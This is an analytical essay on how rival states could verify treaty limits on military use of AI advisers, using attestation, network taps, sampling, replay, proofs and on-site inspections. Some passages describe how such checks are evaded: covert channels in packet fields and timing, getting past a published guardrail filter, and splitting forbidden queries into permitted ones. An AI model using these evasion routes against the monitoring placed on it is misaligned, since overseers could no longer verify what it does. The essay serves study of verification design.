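Writing style is also poor evidence of whether an officer took a model's advice, because it reflects how a paper was worded rather than where its recommendation came from. An officer may work out a recommendation alone and ask a model to tidy the English, and the paper will look machine-written. Another may take a recommendation from a model and rewrite it in fresh words, and the paper will look human. A verifier will also rarely have the papers that matter, because governments publish press releases and keep their options papers secret.

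A closer approach is to compare the content of a policy with what a model would suggest. Something like this happened in April 2025, when President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world. The US Trade Representative published the method, which in slightly simplified form was:

tariff = (imports − exports) ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε is how strongly buyers respond to prices, and φ is how much of a tariff ends up in the price. The office set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1, so the formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result and set a minimum of 10 per cent. For China, a deficit of about $295 billion on imports of $439 billion gave 67 per cent, and therefore a tariff of 34 per cent.

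Within a day, people on social media had asked several chatbots for an easy way to set tariffs that would even out trade deficits. The Verge reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave much the same calculation. Many readers took this as evidence that an official had asked a chatbot.

Perhaps one had, but the match does not show it. Dividing the deficit by imports is a very simple calculation, and an official in a hurry could easily have thought of it. The models had learned from human writing about trade, so a person and a model could get the same idea from the same books. The people testing the chatbots also knew the answer already and wrote questions that pointed towards it. Outsiders had an unusual advantage in this case because the government had published its method in full. An options paper on the collision at sea would contain no formula, and a competent officer and a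 competent model would probably suggest several of the same options.

### What armies ask to buy

China's armed forces buy a good deal of software from civilian firms, and they advertise for it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The paper highlights requests in which the PLA itself describes advisory uses, including decision-support systems that would use openly available data for strategic decisions and others for tactical decisions such as targeting.

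Other researchers have found requests that name particular language models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions tenders to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, though as part of an argument for restricting chip exports. Reuters counted about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated bodies in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that defence companies have also won contracts to develop AI tools for the Chinese forces. But Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese defence ministry answered its questions (Taipei Times, 2025).

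A tender shows that somebody wanted a system, and a contract shows that somebody agreed to supply one. The supplier may still deliver late or not at all, and the officers may never use the product. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by the private intelligence company Recorded Future, treats the PLA's interest in the technology as clear but says only that the PLA has "likely procured" it for intelligence work. None of these sources shows that a particular planning office used a language model during a particular crisis, as most of the sample clauses would require.

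Tenders are still the best public evidence about China's military use of models, and they reveal far more than its official papers. They are most useful for showing which tasks a military wants help with, which could help a negotiator predict which clauses the other side would resist. They would probably not remain useful as evidence of a breach, because the PLA doesn't have to advertise a purchase that a treaty forbids. It could place the order through a civilian company or label the product as office software. It could also avoid buying anything, since DeepSeek and Moonshot give their models away and a staff with a spare server could download the files.

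### Suppliers, leaks and admissions

Some of the clearest evidence about American use came from a contract dispute. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, neither of which concerned advice, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. While arguing its case in public, Anthropic said that American defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude for work that included intelligence analysis and operational planning. A foreign intelligence service could read this on the company's website.

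A supplier may know less than outsiders assume about how a government uses its model. American forces reportedly had Claude running inside Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, when they struck Iran in 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in it, according to The Next Web. He had reasons to say little, but his answer is plausible, because a developer may see very little of what happens when a customer runs its model on a classified network through another company's software. Even with Anthropic's full cooperation, a verifier might learn only that the Pentagon had the model. If a government uses a downloaded model, the developer may not even know that the government has it.

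Insiders can sometimes supply the missing evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the US military had used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The account of Israeli officers approving targets in 20 seconds also came from people who had done the job. Insider accounts are the only unilateral evidence of how far people relied on a machine. They are also the hardest to check, since unnamed sources may be mistaken or have a grievance. Legal protection for whistleblowers might produce more of these accounts, but that requires the other state's consent.

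Officials' own statements and public records requests have also revealed their use of chatbots. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he had been using a chatbot to help him think through decisions. In Britain, New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including a request for podcasts he might appear on. Kristersson and Taylor spoke freely because they saw nothing wrong in what they were doing, but a sensible official would not disclose such use if a treaty prohibited it.

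### Do open societies reveal more?

Almost all of these disclosures came from democracies, which supports a common worry about reciprocal limits, that newspapers could reveal American violations to China but would give the United States no such help with China. The American government also deliberately publishes a great deal. *Cursory Analysis of LLMs in the US Gov July 2025* (2025), an informal post whose author asks readers to treat it with caution, counted more than 2,100 listed uses of AI at 41 federal agencies and estimated that 115 involved language models.

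The worry that the United States reveals more than China is partly right. An American company can argue with the Pentagon in public, and a journalist can print what an officer says, with much less risk than in China. But the rules for the federal list of AI uses exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which do most of the work that a treaty would cover. The government's openness about civilian uses, such as food inspectors' chatbots, also does not extend to the papers that reach a president in a crisis. A government that reveals little about its leaders' habits may still have to tell its suppliers what it wants. China has published thousands of military tenders that CSET's researchers could read from Washington.

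The number of people involved probably matters more than the kind of society. Suppose that each person who knows of a forbidden practice has a chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p*, the chance that any one person who knows the secret exposes it within a year, is 1 per cent in an open society and 0.1 per cent in a closed one. If all 500 members of a planning staff know, the chance of exposure within the year is about 99 per cent in the open state and 39 per cent in the closed one. An American negotiator would be right to call that difference unfair. If only five people close to the leader know, the chances fall to about 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent, and both governments could expect to keep the secret for years.

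## Proving what a declared AI system did

A government that wanted to convince its rival that it was complying could open its AI servers to agreed checks, so that the rival didn't have to guess from encrypted traffic and procurement notices. But the best evidence of compliance is the questions its staff asked the AI, and these can be sensitive. A list of what American planners asked a model on the night of a collision at sea, for example, would be very valuable to China. Researchers designed most of the techniques for keeping such questions secret with large data centres in mind, and no one has yet put the full procedure into practice.

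The planning staff from the earlier calculation is a smaller test case. Its 500 members use a model that runs on two servers in their building. Each member sends it 40 requests a day, for a total of 100,000 in a five-day week. In this example, their government has accepted the crisis clause, so during a declared crisis they may use the model to translate and summarise, but not to write or rank military options.

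### The procedure in outline

1. The Prover lists the two servers, and inspectors check the machines and their cables against the list.
2. The Prover publishes cryptographic commitments that fix which model and which software the servers run.
3. The servers record every request and answer, along with the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
4. Attestation by the processors, or a tap on the cables, ties the records to the listed machines. The Verifier receives a short code for each batch of records but not the records.
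5. The two sides draw a random sample of the week's requests.
6. A facility that both sides trust re-runs the sampled answers to check that the declared model wrote them, and classifies the requests under the crisis clause.
7. The facility releases a yes or a no.

Much of this comes from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft in which Cankaya (2026) invites readers to find mistakes. The Prover has to hand over the codes before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could rewrite requests after learning which ones the facility would examine.

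The codes come from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. For each record the Prover publishes

code = hash(random number, record)

Without the random number, a rival who suspected that an officer had typed a particular sentence could hash that sentence and look for a match. When the Prover later opens the record, it also reveals the random number so that anyone can recompute the code.

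If the Prover sent one code for each request, its rival would still see from the number of codes that the staff's workload jumped on the night of the collision. Sending a single code every hour would hide this. A commitment shows only that a record hasn't changed since the Prover committed to it. The record could have been false or incomplete from the start, so the Verifier also needs some way to link the records to the machines.

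### Attestation

A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, could link a declared AI system to a particular answer. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program loads, the processor computes a hash of its code. The program can then request a signed statement containing that hash and a hash of one question and its answer. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates and compares the program's hash with one computed from the agreed source code. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the agreed program handled that exchange.

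*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for a commercial version of this problem. A company may claim that a safety filter checks everything its AI agent writes, but customers cannot tell whether this is true. The researchers put the filter in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud, so that a reply could carry signed evidence that the filter had run. They then tried to cheat by changing the filter's code (10 attempts), the signed evidence (100) and the reply (100), and the checks caught every attempt. The protection made the system 34 per cent slower on average. The protected machine cost about 18 times as much to rent as a basic one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

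A planning staff could use the same arrangement, with a filter that logs every request and blocks any that ask for military options. But in this experiment the language model ran on its supplier's servers, outside the protected environment, so the signed statement covered the filter but not the model. The filter for unsafe content caught only 54 per cent of unsafe messages. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. They add that the filter's code has to be public, which lets a dishonest operator work out how to get past it.

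According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use trusted execution environments (TEEs) in their products to show customers that nobody at the company can read their requests to an AI. Nvidia's H100 chips support TEEs, although the largest models do not fit in a single one. Gloria Z considers the biggest problem to be the difficulty of checking what is inside a chip (hardware auditability).

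*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that attestation moves the customer's trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware. This problem is worse between rival states. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have to believe that none of them had helped the US government forge a signature. The US would have the same worry about Chinese chips. The hardware would also sit in the Prover's building, and researchers with physical possession of a machine have defeated the protections in current products. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) cautions that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

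### Tapping the cables

The other way to tie records to machines is to leave the servers as they are and monitor their cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a device on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The device hashes all the data that passes and sends the Verifier only the hashes. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the Prover a copy of whatever the Verifier receives. The Prover can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the Verifier received nothing else. Both sides can inspect the splitter, and neither has to trust a chip made by the other.

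The device must also stop the Prover from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. A computer can hide messages in network packet fields whose contents are largely unrestricted, or in the timing of the packets. The device overwrites those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, and evens out the timing. It does not stop messages hidden in the text that users type. If the Prover ran a second, forbidden model on the same servers, that model's answers would have to leave through the tap, where they would not match any declared request.

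The Prover has to keep the original traffic for as long as the agreement requires, which would be easy for a planning staff. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that chatbot services wrap each token they send in about 200 bytes of formatting. At 30 million tokens a day, the staff's answers would take up about 6 gigabytes daily, so one ordinary drive could hold a year of them.

Nobody has built the complete device. Its designers expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months. They designed it for sites with 100,000 or more chips, and two servers would need far less equipment. But the tap is useful only if no other cable or radio link reaches the servers, so the design assumes that someone physically monitors the site. A military headquarters would probably find foreign sensors and inspections much harder to accept than the tap.

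*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) suggests that states could use attestation and taps at the same time. The two methods depend on different hardware, so anyone cheating would have to defeat both.

### How large a sample

Say that one officer breaks the crisis clause ten times a day, so that 50 of the week's 100,000 requests are forbidden. If the facility examines *n* requests at random and recognises every violation it sees, its chance of finding at least one is about

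1 − (1 − 50/100,000)^*n*

| Forbidden requests in the week | Chance of catching at least one with a sample of 2,000 | With a sample of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 95% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 50, all on an undeclared machine | 0% | 0% |

In a large system, the chance that a random sample of a given size includes a forbidden request depends on the share of requests that are forbidden and hardly at all on the total number. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would catch misreporting of 0.1 per cent of records with 96 per cent confidence, regardless of traffic. For a company that answers billions of requests a day, sampling would therefore mean checking only a tiny fraction of them.

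Sampling is less reassuring when checking a planning staff, because as few as five requests may produce a set of options for the leader. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the five, the facility would have to examine about 45,000 requests, nearly half the week's total. But the traffic is light enough that the facility could examine all 100,000. Re-running the answers would take roughly as much hardware as the staff originally used, which was two servers. A smaller sample would protect secrecy better, since checking 2,000 requests exposes only 2 per cent of the staff's questions if something goes wrong at the facility.

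Sampling cannot detect an undeclared system (the last row of the table), however large the sample, because the facility samples only the records of listed machines. An undeclared system could be as small as a desktop computer.

### Re-running the answers

A matching hash shows that the Prover has produced the original record, but not that the declared model wrote the answer in it. To check this, the facility gives the declared model the same request and compares its answer with the recorded one. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the record has to include the seed, the starting number used to generate the random choices.

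Rounding causes a more awkward difference. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). AI chips add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling at once. The resulting tiny difference can change which word the system chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too. If mismatches were common, a Prover could blame any of them on rounding.

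*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the differences are mostly predictable. Results were identical to the last bit when the chip type, the software versions, the model's number format, its division among chips and the number of requests in the batch were all the same. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the Prover needs to log only one more number per step. The exceptions came from software for certain compressed models, which a Prover could avoid. Cankaya also wrote a program that exactly reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so the facility would not need the same chips as the planning staff. However, the program is slow, and the test used a model with 4 billion parameters, while the Japanese hospital's has about a trillion.

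One reader of Cankaya's system overview objected that exact replay would force data centres to freeze all their software or keep revalidating it. After an exchange with Cankaya, the reader dropped the objection for inference but still saw a serious obstacle for training. Advisory use involves only inference, so it is the easier case.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Checking an answer by re-running the calculation means letting another computer read the question. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this. The Prover's computer turns the calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a file showing that they all hold. The Verifier's computer tests the file at random points, and a false calculation would almost certainly fail these tests. In principle, the Verifier can confirm that the committed model produced the answer without learning anything about the private data.

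Until recently, this took too much computing time to be practical. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a pass over 4,096 tokens by a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on a single newer chip, for about 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof. At that rate, proofs for a weekly sample of 2,000 requests would keep one chip busy for 51 hours and cost $128, which a government could easily afford.

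Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a small staff, but no current system fully suits the task. Solberg's proofs reveal some of the values inside the calculation, so they are not zero-knowledge. They also require the staff to use a version of the model that computes only with whole numbers. In one test, that version's most likely next token matched the original's 86 per cent of the time.

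FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps the model secret and works with a model of 400 billion parameters. Solberg reports that it handles passages of 1,024 tokens, which is too short for most intelligence reports, and by default proves only one token of the answer. According to Song, its proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as a model normally needs to read the same text.

Other researchers save time by proving only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the Prover commits to every intermediate value in the network, and the Verifier checks a few randomly chosen paths through it. Song's own system proves random blocks of the calculation and lets the company run its model unchanged. But under the system's default settings, a company could skip almost half the work on every answer and still pass.

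Solberg and Song both start from a customer who knows the question and wants to be sure which model answered it. A planning staff may use a model that anyone can download for free, but it needs to keep its question secret. A proof can also hide the question, but the Prover would then have to prove that the question was allowed. It could run an agreed classifier on the hidden question and prove the classifier's answer. This would at most double the work if the classifier were no larger than the staff's model, but the proof would be only as reliable as the classifier.

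### A building neither side controls alone

Without such proofs, a machine other than the planning staff's own has to read the sampled requests. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two states would build, guard and inspect together, preferably in a third country. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The centre could run without an outside network connection, and each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers if it feared an attack. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they say the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

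In Cankaya's system overview, the checking room would be inside the Prover's site, so that secret data never had to leave, even in encrypted form. At least three separate computers would do each check, including one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. The computers would release a result only if they all agreed, and the Prover would see everything sent to the Verifier.

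The overview distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the Prover cannot supply a record that matches its code, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate whether the cause was a false declaration or a technical fault. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the room, and the two sides also have to investigate. A dishonest Verifier could cause such faults on purpose and leak one bit of information with each, so the agreement would need to limit how many faults are acceptable.

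For an American planning staff, this would mean letting a computer that China trusts read its war plans in a sealed room. Cankaya accepts that practically no leaks from such a room to the Verifier would be tolerable. A single yes or no for the whole weekly sample would reveal very little, far less than 2,000 separate verdicts could. The Pentagon would still want to read the classifier's code, because China could otherwise slip in a test for whether any request mentioned a Taiwanese port. If the answer were "no", the two sides could hardly settle the accusation without somebody reading the request, so the agreement would have to specify who.

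These checks would be easier to accept if they came some time after the model was used, and Harack and colleagues note that a Prover may want such a delay. Options for handling a collision that ended peacefully two years ago are less sensitive than options for a crisis still under way. But a check two years later would not help the Verifier during the crisis.

### Deciding what counts as advice

Re-running a request can show which model answered it, and comparing codes can show whether that model is on an approved list. But deciding whether a request broke the crisis clause takes judgement. "What would happen if the strait closed for a month?" could come from an economist studying shipping or from an officer planning a blockade. Harack and colleagues make the same point about cyber security, where identical requests may come from someone fixing a weakness or someone exploiting it. An officer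 could also split a forbidden question into ten permitted ones and combine the answers by hand.

A person cannot read millions of records and should not read secret ones, so Cankaya's system overview proposes using AI "inspector agents" to judge the requests. The agents' mistakes would matter more than the size of the sample. The content filter in Jin and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of why, although it looked for unsafe messages rather than forbidden requests, and better classifiers exist. It caught 54 per cent of unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe ones. With those error rates, a classifier checking a sample of 2,000 requests would have a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 50 forbidden requests, compared with 63 per cent if it made no mistakes. It would also flag about 220 innocent requests.

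If the facility gave one verdict for the whole sample, a single false alarm would make it answer no even when the staff had been honest. For an honest staff to pass 95 weeks out of 100, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one permitted request in 39,000. The facility could allow a set number of flags before answering no, but then a cheat could stay below that number. Readers of the system overview raised a similar objection, that a cheating state could hide its violations among the false alarms until the Verifier learned to ignore the flags.

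Secrecy makes the classifier less accurate here too. The Prover will want to inspect it before letting it read war plans, and can then test wordings until some pass. The sealed records partly address this, because the facility can recheck them years later with a better classifier, so an officer trying to avoid detection would have to fool future classifiers as well.

A limit that applies regardless of a request's purpose, such as the listed-machines clause, avoids the problem. A rule restricting the staff to one approved model would also avoid it, but would not limit advice.

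### Sealed records of human control

The same sealing method could help with the signature clause, which requires a named officer to check each nuclear option against its sources. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a similar method for weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A state would record what a weapon's operator saw and ordered during an attack. It would keep the record and give a hash of it to an international body. If an incident later raised doubts about human control, the state could open the record, and the hash would show whether anyone had altered it since.

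The record for advice could contain the model's draft, the sources the officer opened, the time spent on each, any changes to the draft and the time of signature. An approval given in 20 seconds, for example, would suggest that the officer had not checked the advice properly. If, weeks after the collision, one government accused the other of acting on unchecked machine advice, the accused government could disclose its record for that night. Disclosing one night's record would reveal far less than a weekly sample, and the government could decide when to do it.

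As with a minimum review time, the record could show that a file was open but not that the officer had read it. Staff could also stage a careful review for the file after the leader had already seen the options, and the hash would confirm only that the staged version had not been changed since. Matching timestamps from a tapped server would make staging harder, but only for the steps that took place on that server. The accused government might also refuse to open the file, saying that it named an intelligence source, and its rival could not tell whether that was the real reason.

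### What is verifiable now, and after five years

Harack and colleagues judged how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement, both immediately and after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
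| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Advisory use has no row of its own, but a planning staff that uses a model in a declared data centre belongs under data-centre computations, so the answer is no today and possibly yes in five years. The forecast allows for secret military work and small data centres. But it covers the whole category, and Harack and colleagues consider rules on using models generally harder to verify than rules on developing them. Their reasons are that people use models in many different settings, the data is sensitive, proofs are slow and even a little use can do harm. All four apply to a planning staff, although slow proofs matter less when there are only 100,000 requests.

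The war plans are about as sensitive as the weapons in the bottom row. Weapons are also harder to verify because they move around and their owners can change the software after an inspection. A server in a headquarters stays in place, but a laptop with a model on it can be moved, so a limit that covered laptops would be closer in difficulty to the bottom row.

Other researchers also doubt that verification would work well today but are hopeful about its future. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical and use security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially, but that the layers that rely on people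 could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of development, but they argue that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology.

On this evidence, the listed-machines clause and a rule about approved models are the best candidates for technical verification within a few years. The crisis clause would need the same equipment and a far more accurate classifier. Sealed records could help verify the signature clause, but they would not prove that anyone had thought about the advice. These methods do almost nothing to verify the total ban, because it covers every machine in the country, including undeclared ones.

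All these judgements concern declared systems. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres and chips as a separate task, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it out of their design.

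## Inspecting government offices and interviewing staff

Cable taps and attestation cover only the machines a state has declared. A Verifier worried about undeclared machines would eventually want to send people into the planning staff's building. Suppose both governments have banned language models from every computer in certain planning offices, a version of the listed-machines clause. One of these offices is a directorate with 500 staff and 600 computers, and the Prover has agreed to admit twelve foreign inspectors on two days' notice.

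### A two-day visit

| Step | What a compliant host must hide | What a cheating host could do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Which crisis or exercise the staff is working on that week | Delete the model, or drive the server away |
| Entry | The layout, the guards' routines, and who sits near the leader's aides | Move the cell that uses the model to another building |
| Inventory of machines | Classified equipment and its weak points | Take away laptops and portable drives |
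| Network diagram | Links to intelligence and command systems, which would help a hacker | Unplug a forbidden link and leave it off the diagram |
| Log review | File names, working hours and the text of any requests | Erase logs, or copy in logs from an innocent machine |
| Interviews | War plans, and the names and habits of the people who write them | Coach the staff and send away anyone who knows too much |
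| Departure | Whatever the inspectors have written down or remembered | Nothing more, since the model can come back the next day |

The inventory would probably produce the best evidence. Six pairs of inspectors, spending ten minutes on each computer, could check all 600 in about 17 hours. They could compare serial numbers with purchase records and look for model files, which are often very large. No host would let a foreigner plug a device into a war-planning computer, but the host's own technician could run a search program that both sides had approved and show the inspectors only whether it found a model. Removing evidence can also leave traces. Most drives record their hours of use, so the host would have to explain why three-year-old computers had week-old drives. It might reply that it routinely destroys old drives for security, which many classified offices do.

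Under this rule, the inspectors could limit their checks to which programs had run and what the computers had connected to, without reading the text of requests.

Finding a model on a listed computer would be clear evidence of a breach, but finding nothing would show only that the 600 computers the inspectors saw held no model during those two days. An officer might still have used a model across the road. The inspectors could not learn much from the host's behaviour either, because honest and dishonest hosts would both spend the two days clearing desks, locking up papers and sending some people home.

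### Entering government buildings in Iraq

The nearest precedents come from Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. The UN offered a formal ceasefire only if Iraq accepted Resolution 687, according to the United Nations' *Field Coverage*. The resolution obliged Iraq to help inspectors find and destroy its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and from UNSCOM, a commission the Security Council set up for the purpose. They had two advantages that inspectors in Washington or Beijing would lack, because Iraq had just lost a war and they could ask the Security Council to threaten force.

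Advance notice gives a government time to move what inspectors are looking for. David Kay (2000), in *Interview with David Kay*, recalled that on the second nuclear inspection in Iraq, in June 1991, the IAEA still told Iraq at least a day ahead where its team wanted to go. Iraqi forces kept moving their equipment or refusing entry. Kay then arrived unannounced at a military camp, where the commander refused to open the gate but let inspectors climb a water tower. From there they saw a convoy leaving by a back exit with parts of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, put the convoy at nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. A language model would be easier to move, since one officer could take it out of a planning office on a portable drive.

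That September, acting on intelligence, Kay's team searched two buildings in the centre of Baghdad for records of the nuclear weapons programme. At the first, Iraqi officials expelled the inspectors and promised to deliver the papers to their hotel, but several items were missing when the papers arrived, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*. At the second, the inspectors loaded the documents into their cars and refused to give them up, and Iraqi forces kept the inspectors in the car park for four days. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes their release to a threat of enforcement by the Security Council, but UNSCOM had also made concessions, such as agreeing to catalogue the papers jointly with Iraq.

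The documents included a progress report on the design of an atomic bomb, as well as payrolls and organisation charts that showed how large the programme was. This is the closest precedent for what a Verifier of AI advice would want, which is paper evidence of what an office has been doing. But Thorne attributes the find to a "security lapse" by the Iraqis, and a Verifier cannot count on similar lapses.

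The Iraqi mission complained in its *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991) that the inspectors had photocopied the personal files of industrial staff during the search. UNSCOM wanted such files to work out how the programme was organised, but a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose whom to recruit. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Kay's team, while still in the car park, sent its findings by satellite telephone to the US State Department, and that the UN later apologised for this.

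In July 1992 Iraq refused to let inspectors into its Ministry of Agriculture. UNSCOM said it had reliable information that the building held weapons archives. According to a White House chronology, Iraq let the inspectors in only after members of the Security Council threatened enforcement. Under the deal that admitted them, experts from countries that had not fought Iraq, including Switzerland and Finland, replaced some members of the team (Los Angeles Times, 1992). When the inspectors entered after three weeks, they found nothing directly related to banned weapons. Their leader, Achim Biermann, said that relevant material could have left the building in the meantime (The Christian Science Monitor, *UN Inspectors Come Up Empty*, 1992). Iraq's official press called the result a victory.

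The visits most like an inspection of a leader's own offices were those to eight presidential sites in Iraq in 1998. The United Nations (1998) and Iraq agreed on special procedures for these sites in February. Kofi Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General*, required at least two senior diplomats to accompany each team as observers and told inspectors to behave in a way that suited the place.

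Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* includes the report of Charles Duelfer, who led the inspectors. About 70 of them looked into roughly 1,000 buildings in eight days. Duelfer stressed that they were surveying the sites rather than searching them, and that Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. Outside Baghdad they found no documents or computers. Iraq said it had emptied the buildings because it expected air strikes, which was plausible, since the United States had been threatening them. In Baghdad the inspectors spot-checked a few computers, although Iraq objected on national security grounds. Iraqi minders often outnumbered the inspectors by five to one and crowded the rooms so much that inspectors sometimes asked them to wait outside. The two sides never settled whether inspectors could keep coming back. Iraq maintained that it had agreed to visits only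 for a limited period.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a gentler procedure that states accepted voluntarily. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The accused state must allow the inspection but can use managed access, which means agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. For example, it can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms instead of seeing them all.

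These rules suit chemicals better than software. A factory that has made nerve agent may still have traces of it in the pipes after managers have removed every document. If a planning office could log off its computers, inspectors would see only blank screens. The host can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving in the meantime, but they cannot search people or their private cars, so someone could carry out a model on a pocket-sized drive.

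No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 28 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, but a government that requests an inspection must also publicly accuse another, risk finding nothing and expect a request in return. States have been readier to accept routine visits. The New START nuclear treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia to each conduct up to 18 inspections a year without alleging a violation. A limit on AI advisers could use a similar quota.

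### Enough to reassure, enough to attack

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though American officials took its resistance to inspections as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also slept in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected.

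Coe and Vaynman generalise this into a model with one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. An agreement saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer part of the saving as a reward for restraint. Leaving out a discount for delay, the potential cheat will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not succeeded, *S* is the benefit that the cheat stands to lose, *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. Better monitoring raises τ, so there is some level at which cheating stops being worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

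Inspections must also be safe for the state being inspected. Inspectors who can see whether a base holds banned missiles can also see how to attack it. If the inspecting state learns too much, it will gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement, and the other state, expecting this, will refuse to let inspectors in. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would deter cheating without endangering the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman found much the same when both states can arm and each monitors the other, as they would under a reciprocal limit.

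The model counts λ towards detection because it assumes that successful arming becomes known at once. But a secret AI adviser would work from the first day, and outsiders might never find out. The condition then becomes roughly τ*S* ≥ *G* − *k*, where *G* is the adviser's value over the period and *k* is close to zero. If the adviser were worth a tenth as much to a government as the agreement, a one-in-ten chance of detection would be enough to deter it. To have that chance of finding a single offending office among 1,000, inspectors would have to search 100 of them, and few governments would let a rival into that many of their planning offices.

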